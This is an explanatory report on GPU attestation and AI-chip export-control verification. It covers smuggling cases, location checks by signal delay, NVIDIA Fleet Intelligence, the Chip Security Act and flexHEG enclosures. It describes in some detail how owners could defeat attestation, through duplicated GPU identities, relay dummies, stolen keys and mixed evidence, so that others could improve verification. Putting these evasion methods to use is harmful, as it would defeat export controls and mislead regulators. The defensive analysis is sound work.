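An owner claims to have eight GPUs in a server but has only one. The verifier sends eight requests with eight nonces, and the server passes them all to the same GPU, which returns eight fresh, valid reports.

In Intel's joint attestation service, one request can cover up to eight NVIDIA GPUs. The result has a separate identifier for each GPU and a single field that summarises whether they all passed. Intel tells customers to check mainly the summary field, but a careful verifier also compares the identifiers to confirm that a request for eight GPUs returned eight different ones.

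The same deception is possible across a fleet. An owner with 500 GPUs could claim 1,000 by having each one answer for two servers. A verifier that checks each server separately would miss the duplicates, so it has to keep the identifiers from every server and look for repeats. This needs no new hardware, but if several verifiers each check part of the fleet, they have to share identifiers.

### A genuine GPU in the wrong machine

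In another case, an installer replaces a new GPU in a customer's eight-GPU server with a used one of the same model. All eight GPUs are still genuine, with different identities and approved firmware, so their reports pass. The buyer can detect the swap only by comparing the GPUs' identities with the platform certificate or the purchase record.

A key inside the GPU also does not identify the board around it. In 2023, news reports showed factories in China removing the GPU and memory from RTX 4090 gaming cards and mounting them on new boards better suited to AI servers. If a data-centre GPU were moved this way, its key would still work, and the verifier could not detect the new power circuits and connectors unless the board had a separate identity.

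Whole servers can also end up in the wrong place. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack in China to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had shipped a server, later found in Shanghai, to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The parts in such a server can all be genuine and in their original positions, so its platform certificate would still match. An identity key could help investigators identify the server's first buyer, but it does not show where the server is.

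### A device missing from the list

Suppose all 52 parts on a server's list pass attestation, but somebody has also installed a small card that copies data to an outside network. No check fails, because the verifier never sent the card a request.

The remedy is to compare the inventory with the parts present and look for both missing and unlisted parts. The boot firmware that de Freitas and colleagues built makes a similar check on PCIe and USB devices. It also records the SPDM results in a TPM so that a remote verifier can check them later.

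Neither measure detects a device that does not identify itself. De Freitas and colleagues consider, among other threats, an assembly-line employee who solders spy hardware to a board. Hardware that only monitors the wires would not appear in the firmware's list. Link encryption would keep it from reading the traffic, and X-rays or physical inspection could reveal it.

### A stolen key used by software

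An attacker extracts the identity key from one GPU and loads it into an ordinary program, which can then report any firmware. Link encryption does not prevent this, because the program can also set up an encrypted session, which proves only that the other side has the key.

If a program impersonates a GPU using a copy of its identity, the same identity appearing in two places would expose the fraud, but an attacker can avoid this by destroying the original GPU or keeping it switched off. The verifier could also set a computation that only a real GPU could finish in the time allowed, but the program could send the work to a rented GPU.

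A list of approved chips limits the damage from a stolen key, because an operator that accepts only its own chips will reject a key stolen from somebody else's. The list gives no protection if the stolen key belongs to a chip on it, which is likely when the owner is the attacker.

### Binding the GPU's report to the processor's

A confidential virtual machine with a GPU involves two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Intel's service accepts both together, checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA's service and returns a combined result. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone because the processor controls the flow of data to the GPU.

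Two valid reports in one package can still come from different machines. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, describe attacks that mix evidence from several machines in this way. To prevent them, the reports have to refer to each other. One method works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine opens an encrypted session with the GPU and gets a signed GPU report that contains the nonce.
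3. It hashes the GPU's report together with the record of the session, and puts the result in the processor's report. Intel's format has a 64-byte field for data of this kind.
4. The processor signs its report.
5. The verifier checks both signatures, recalculates the hash and compares it with the value in the processor's report.

If an attacker substitutes another GPU's report, the hashes differ. The verifier also has to check the virtual machine's software, because that software selects the GPU report to hash and the GPU to use.

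*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, proposes a standard format for results of this kind on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its stated purpose is to prevent substitution by cryptographically tying the processor, virtual machine and GPUs together. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, the security firm CENSUS reports on a joint check of Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in Google's cloud. It found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but that some weaknesses needed attention.

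The combined evidence is only as strong as the processor's report. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers showed that their attack on the processor also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes this to the lack of a link between the GPU's report and a particular virtual machine. Binding the reports would prevent the simple reuse of a GPU report, but someone with the processor's signing key could also forge the binding.

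AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of its design. Intel (2025) also still considers such attacks out of scope. Both positions are consistent with the companies' published threat models, so the customer has to find out who has physical access to the server.

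### Tying a processor to an owner or a place

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post, argues that people often confuse proof of what software is running with proof of who has custody of the machine. The post treats custody as a separate claim that needs its own signed evidence. Several schemes try to supply it:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What the verifier checks |
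|---|---|---|
| AMD VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | A signing key that AMD issues for that company |
| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | A machine identifier in the owner's certificate |
| TEE Anchor | The owner | A chip identifier in the owner's certificate |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company | A TPM report that matches the processor's report |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | A shared registry of chips and their locations |

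In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the owner signs a certificate that contains the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the processor's report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the certificate. A report relayed from somebody else's machine has a different identifier and fails. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel processors. Sakurai also tried the method with AMD and Arm evidence, though the Arm evidence came from an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

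Data Center Execution Assurance, a scheme from Rezabek and colleagues, compares measurements of the same boot in two reports, one from the processor and one from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. It detects evidence assembled from different machines even if the host's software is malicious. Fetching the TPM's report takes longer, about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical one, according to Sakurai's summary of their results. The prototype supports only Intel processors because AMD's lack the necessary running record of measurements.

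All but the last of these schemes assume that the owner or cloud company is honest about its own machines. That is enough for a bank checking that its data is in a particular company's data centre, but it doesn't help against an owner who certifies a processor and then moves it to another country, because the certificate still matches. The Proof of Cloud Alliance addresses this more directly. Its members witness machines in person and attach tamper-evident radio tags. Sakurai considers these steps costly, but they are the only ones in the table in which an independent person looks at the hardware.

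### Dummy servers at an inspection

Recent smuggling prosecutions show the risk of inspectors relying on labels. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

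To hide this, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That December, before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, surveillance cameras recorded people using a hair dryer to loosen serial number stickers and move them to the replicas.

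One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Sun's plea, and reports that Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges. The third defendant is at large, and Super Micro itself is not a defendant. The details about the dummies remain allegations against Liaw, but the photographs and Sun's plea make the case unusually strong evidence that inspection fraud happens.

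A basic attestation check would have exposed these dummies, because a machine that does not work cannot sign anything. The inspector would not have needed to check every server. If only a tenth had been dummies, a random sample of 30 would have included at least one about 96% of the time. But the inspector would have had to unpack the sampled servers and connect them to power.

Smugglers who expected such a check could equip a dummy with a small computer and a network connection to relay each request to the real server in China. The inspector could make this much harder by connecting the server only to the inspector's own equipment and looking for hidden modems. A few genuine servers could still answer for many dummies, unless the inspector recorded every GPU's identity and compared it with the manufacturer's sales records. The inspector would also have to choose the sample on the spot, or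 the smugglers could put their few genuine servers where the inspector was going to look.

In another US case, the aim was to make the GPUs look less valuable. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers in American warehouses replaced NVIDIA's labels with those of a fake company called "SANDKYAN", and the export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. A signed attestation report would have identified the maker regardless of the label, but customs officers would have had to install and start a GPU to get one, so at a port, a trained person who recognises the hardware is probably quicker.

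Similar disputes continue over hardware that outsiders cannot easily count. Singapore has charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain NVIDIA chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysia is investigating a subsidiary of the computing company Megaspeed, which has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs. An audit based on serial stickers would have the weakness that the Super Micro case exposed. Signed reports with a distinct identity for each GPU, collected on site and matched to sales records, would be much better evidence that the GPUs were present on the day of the audit.

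## Use of attestation in AI chip governance

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that were discovered. Some US lawmakers now want exported chips to provide evidence of their location, and attestation is an obvious starting point because recent AI chips already support it.

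### Five claims about an exported chip

A regulator might want evidence for five claims:

| Claim | What attestation supplies | What the regulator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is the one exported | A signature from a key that the manufacturer certified | A record that links each key to a buyer and an export licence |
| It runs approved firmware | Signed measurements | Reference values, a minimum version and repeated checks |
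| It is in an allowed place | Proof of which key answered | Timed messages from known places, or an inspection |
| It has not joined a banned cluster | The identity of each chip that answers | Signed evidence of which chips exchange data |
| Its work stayed within limits | Nothing about past work | A meter that the owner cannot alter, and a total across all the chips |

The record of exported chips is the easiest addition. Epoch AI, a research group, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centre than it imported from NVIDIA. With a record of every exported chip's key, a regulator could request a signed response from each imported GPU and list those that did not return one. Investigators would then know which GPUs to look for, though not where they had gone.

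Firmware checks matter in AI chip governance mainly because the other claims depend on firmware. If a GPU's firmware counts operations or responds to location requests, an owner who can replace the firmware can falsify the counts or the responses.

### Clusters and total computation

A cluster is a group of chips connected closely enough to work on one task, such as training a model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting rules for clusters with fast networking and speeds above 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

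An SPDM report covers one device and does not list the other chips that device works with. A chip could in principle sign a list of the devices with which it shares link encryption keys, but no current standard requires this. The owner could also move the data over an ordinary network, and the list would not show those connections. Ansari counts training spread over several sites among the main threats to controls based on computing power.

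Limits on total computation are even harder to verify. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, the EU, the US and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

Suppose 10,000 GPUs each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, but each GPU has performed only 10²¹. A regulator therefore has to add up the counts from all the GPUs used for the model. An owner who left out half of them would halve the reported total, even if each count was accurate.

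The H100 already has counters for operations and for traffic on its links. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against a hostile owner, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can access them. One alternative would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up only 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. But nobody has built a working prototype of an on-chip meter for this purpose. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, followed by another four years before enough chips have the meter.

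*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, points out that attestation can confirm only quantities that the hardware meters, such as operations, tokens or running time. Even if the meter is perfect, people or institutions outside the chip have to judge whether the work caused harm.

Regulators can also look for signs of AI training outside the chip. Ansari reports that software using power and network data has identified training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose owners cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who disguise their work.

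### Location from signal delay

The timing that rules out distant relays can also show roughly where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark" servers at known places:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a request with a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number and returns it.
3. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest possible distance to the chip.

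If t is the total delay, s the shortest time in which the chip can sign, and v the speed of the signal, the greatest distance is:

d = v × (t − s) / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 10 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 8 to sign. That leaves at most 2 milliseconds for the round trip. Signals in optical fibre usually travel 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Radio links can be faster, so a cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum and get 300 kilometres. A round trip through fibre to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

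A busy network or a relay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, puts the location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai, but it may not show which side of a border a data centre is on.

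The main weakness is the signing key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract it. A smuggler could then leave the key in a small computer in Malaysia and use the GPU in China. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical characteristics instead. Their method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but those tests do not show whether it could distinguish hundreds of thousands of GPUs of the same model.

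### CSET's assessment of accuracy and cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares methods of locating chips by whether the methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by video or post, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates from network connections did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed other criteria.

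The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Tavenner reports that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This strongly supports timing within the model, but the results depend on assumptions about smugglers' behaviour that nobody has tested in the field. CSET itself stresses that location checks have significant shortcomings. It expects them to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, and recommends following up the leads with inspections.

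CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". An earlier study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a different, software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Software is the cheapest place to put the signing function but also the least secure. A hardware change would be the most secure but could not cover chips already sold, so CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

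These details of CSET's analysis come from a critic, Mark Dalton, in R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). Dalton objects that a network path into the chip's secure area would create a new way to attack it, and that the 39 to 500 landmark servers would themselves be targets. Some export-controlled chips also lack the necessary secure area.

The objection about the network path is strongest if the chip has to communicate by itself. In ordinary attestation, software on the host carries the messages and the chip only signs them, so a location check does not have to open a new connection. The check would still need new firmware in a sensitive part of the chip, and the flaws found in Caliptra 2.x show that added functions can introduce serious errors.

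### Fleet Intelligence, the largest known deployment

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, the largest publicly reported use of GPU attestation outside a manufacturer's own machines. It began as a maintenance tool that reports temperatures, power use and faults.

The customer installs a program, called an agent, on each server. NVIDIA describes the integrity check as follows:

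1. The agent requests measurements from the GPU, which signs them with a key certified under NVIDIA's root.
2. The agent sends the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
3. That service compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
4. The customer sees the result on a dashboard. The check runs once a day or on demand.

Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but attests only the last two, so the number of GPUs with a daily signed report could be well below 100,000. Allen, a policy researcher, told a House committee that industry sources dated large-scale smuggling of the H100, a Hopper GPU, to early 2024. Some of the best-documented smuggling therefore involved GPUs that the service can monitor but not attest. The H100 itself can be attested, as Gu and colleagues did with one in confidential computing mode.

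NVIDIA originally made the service optional but now plans to require it of "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. They would use it to show the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the wider overhaul of NVIDIA's compliance is a shift from its earlier opposition to tighter controls.

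The service's evidence of a GPU's location is weaker than its evidence of the GPU's firmware. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to locate GPUs. NVIDIA says the GPU signs its own measurements, while the agent gathers the other data on a server that the operator controls. A dishonest operator could alter the agent to send false data, unless NVIDIA also times signed responses from the GPU itself.

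### Independent checks and missing reports

The Fleet Intelligence agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. The verification, however, takes place in NVIDIA's service, against NVIDIA's reference values.

BIS could verify the GPUs' signatures itself, using its own nonces and NVIDIA's published reference values, much as the customer's verifier did in Gu and colleagues' tests. BIS would then not depend on NVIDIA's pass or fail result, or on a report that the operator downloaded and could have edited. It would still depend on NVIDIA to certify only real GPUs and publish accurate reference values.

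NVIDIA also has a conflict of interest because it earns money from the customers it would be reporting. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks. CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

If an operator switches the agent off, the only immediate effect is that the reports stop. The GPU keeps working. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and says its GPUs contain no kill switches. Suppose a provider has 10,000 GPUs and 300 of them stop reporting in one month. Some may be under repair or on a disconnected network, and others may be in China. To find out, somebody has to inspect the site or require the provider to produce the GPUs.

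Any penalty has to come from outside the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official NVIDIA partners. That status matters to a company that wants to buy more GPUs, but much less to a buyer who plans to make one large purchase and disappear. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, a US reseller with a base in Malaysia told Martin (2026) that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval.

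Attestation also does not detect remote use, even when the reported location is correct. A company in China can rent a GPU that is legally in Malaysia, and every identity, firmware and location check will pass. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules on remote access that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries. Enforcing limits on remote use requires evidence about customers, which GPU attestation does not provide.

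### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Act would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year of enactment the Commerce Department must require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable.

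The mechanism does not have to use the chip's signature. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), an account of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, "company attestations" and signal timing as options. An attestation here is a statement by a company. If the Commerce Department accepted such statements alone, the law could take effect without chips signing anything.

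Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, rightly points out that the inspection option in the text calls for "periodic" audits, and that an operator who knows an audit's date can prepare for it. According to Allen's testimony, smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines.

In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law, but lawmakers were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of measures on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This is encouraging for the act's supporters, but the report does not name the individual bills, so it does not settle whether the act will be in the final text.

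### The dispute over feasibility

The bill's sponsors say the technology exists. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine, so the evidence that they agreed is Foster's memory of the conversation.

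AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that NVIDIA has acknowledged it could build a system to send limited data about location and configuration. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports location checks, reports a demonstration of signal timing on H100s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers and layers of other equipment.

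The two sides are partly talking about different tests. Fleet Intelligence is strong evidence that a manufacturer can collect data from many GPUs when their operators cooperate. Nobody has published a large trial in which operators tried to cheat, so the industry is right to call that case "untested".

### Kill switches and operating licences

NVIDIA has summarised its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they agree. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause from an earlier version of the bill, which says the act must not be interpreted as requiring mechanisms that impair a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch.

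Buyers' suspicion has commercial consequences for NVIDIA. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and mentioned US lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. GPU firmware is mostly secret, so NVIDIA had little means of proving this to Chinese officials, who had little means of checking it themselves.

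The clause against kill switches reassures buyers, but it removes the most direct way to enforce attestation. An owner who ignores an attestation request loses nothing unless somebody withholds something. In an early study of on-chip governance, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed operating licences for data-centre chips. A chip would need a valid licence to do certain work, and the regulator could issue one only after a satisfactory attestation report.

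A GPU smuggled the day after its 90-day licence was renewed would work for 89 more days and then stop. *Resourced Authority* describes a licence with a usage limit and an expiry date that the chip checks locally, so that a network failure does not interrupt work. Foster plans to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

A licence that expires works as a kill switch even if nobody can send a command to stop the chip, because whoever controls the licensing key can shut down every chip by refusing to renew. An error or a theft could also stop lawful data centres, and a rival state would be unwise to depend on a key under US control.

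### FlexHEG and designs that rivals could trust

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design meant to solve this problem of trust between states. It seals the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor.

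The guarantee processor could sign claims about the chip's work that ordinary attestation cannot support. Processors in different enclosures would authenticate one another and combine their records. An owner could then prove that a model's training used less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact figure. The processors could also enforce a maximum cluster size, because each one controls which devices its chip can exchange data with.

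If somebody tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would erase the signing keys and could also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. However, they also suggest that the processor could block the chip if it did not receive a firmware update about every three months, which would give the people who sign updates much the same power as a licensing authority.

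They propose sharing that power. The rules could be controlled by the chip's owner, a government or a group of states that must agree on changes. The design would be open source so that each state could examine it. Each state would also monitor production, because an open design does not prove that the factory followed it.

Ansari notes that advocates have recommended Caliptra or OpenTitan, another open root of trust, as a basis for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Caliptra could supply the processor's identity and check its firmware, but the enclosure, the data inspection and the rules would all be new.

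Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats flexHEG as one point on a spectrum and argues that existing confidential computing can already protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. However, protecting a model from others with its owner's cooperation is easier than restraining the owner.

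### Careless operators, smugglers and states

The designers of SPDM, DICE and Caliptra mostly had in mind an owner who wants honest answers about parts that somebody else might have tampered with. Export controls and treaties have to deal with owners who may want the verifier to be wrong. How much this matters depends on the owner:

| | Careless operator | Smuggler | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the machines running | Use or sell chips in a forbidden country | Do forbidden work in secret |
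| Likely response to a request | Answers honestly | Stays silent, or uses an extracted key | Answers for declared sites and conceals others |
| Physical attacks | None | Affordable ones that leave the chip working | Any, including opening the package |
| Most useful evidence | Old firmware, missing chips | Silence, slow answers, repeated identities | Inspections, broken seals, gaps in chip records |

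If an operator is careless, existing attestation is enough to detect outdated firmware and identify chips that have gone missing after a repair or resale. The operator has no reason to interfere with the agent, and a daily report takes few resources. Fleet Intelligence is already useful for these checks, but its main gaps are incomplete coverage and a lack of independent verification.

The easiest option for a smuggler is to ignore attestation requests, because today's GPUs work without anyone's permission. A missing response can give the regulator a lead, but only if the regulator has a list of exported chips and follows up on those for which it has received no response.

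A smuggler who wants the missing GPU to appear present has a harder task. The key has to stay in the allowed country while the GPU works in the forbidden one, so the smuggler needs both intact. A counterfeiter can use an attack that destroys the chip to extract its key, but a smuggler can't, so designs that ruin the chip when somebody opens its package protect better against smuggling than against counterfeiting. The greater danger is an attack that leaves the chip working, such as TEE.fail's attack on Intel servers. There is no public evidence that smugglers have done this to GPUs, and at present they don't need to.

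A state can do all of this on a larger scale. It has the resources to open chip packages, an attack that Caliptra's threat model excludes, and it may be able to compel a manufacturer in its territory to sign false evidence. It can also make its own chips without attestation, so even a perfect record of exported GPUs would not include all of its computing power.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist tampering even by states. Ansari proposes a more modest standard, that enclosures show evidence of tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals on nuclear material do. Such seals don't prevent cheating, but an inspector can see when one is broken. This standard is more realistic for hardware that a state may hold for years, but it works only if the state admits inspectors. A country that has signed a treaty might admit them in exchange for the same access to its rivals,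 but a country that relies on smuggled chips has no such reason to.

Ansari warns that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least developed, and that by the time they are deployed, a few companies may no longer make nearly all the advanced chips. A state unwilling to accept metered chips could then more easily buy or build others.
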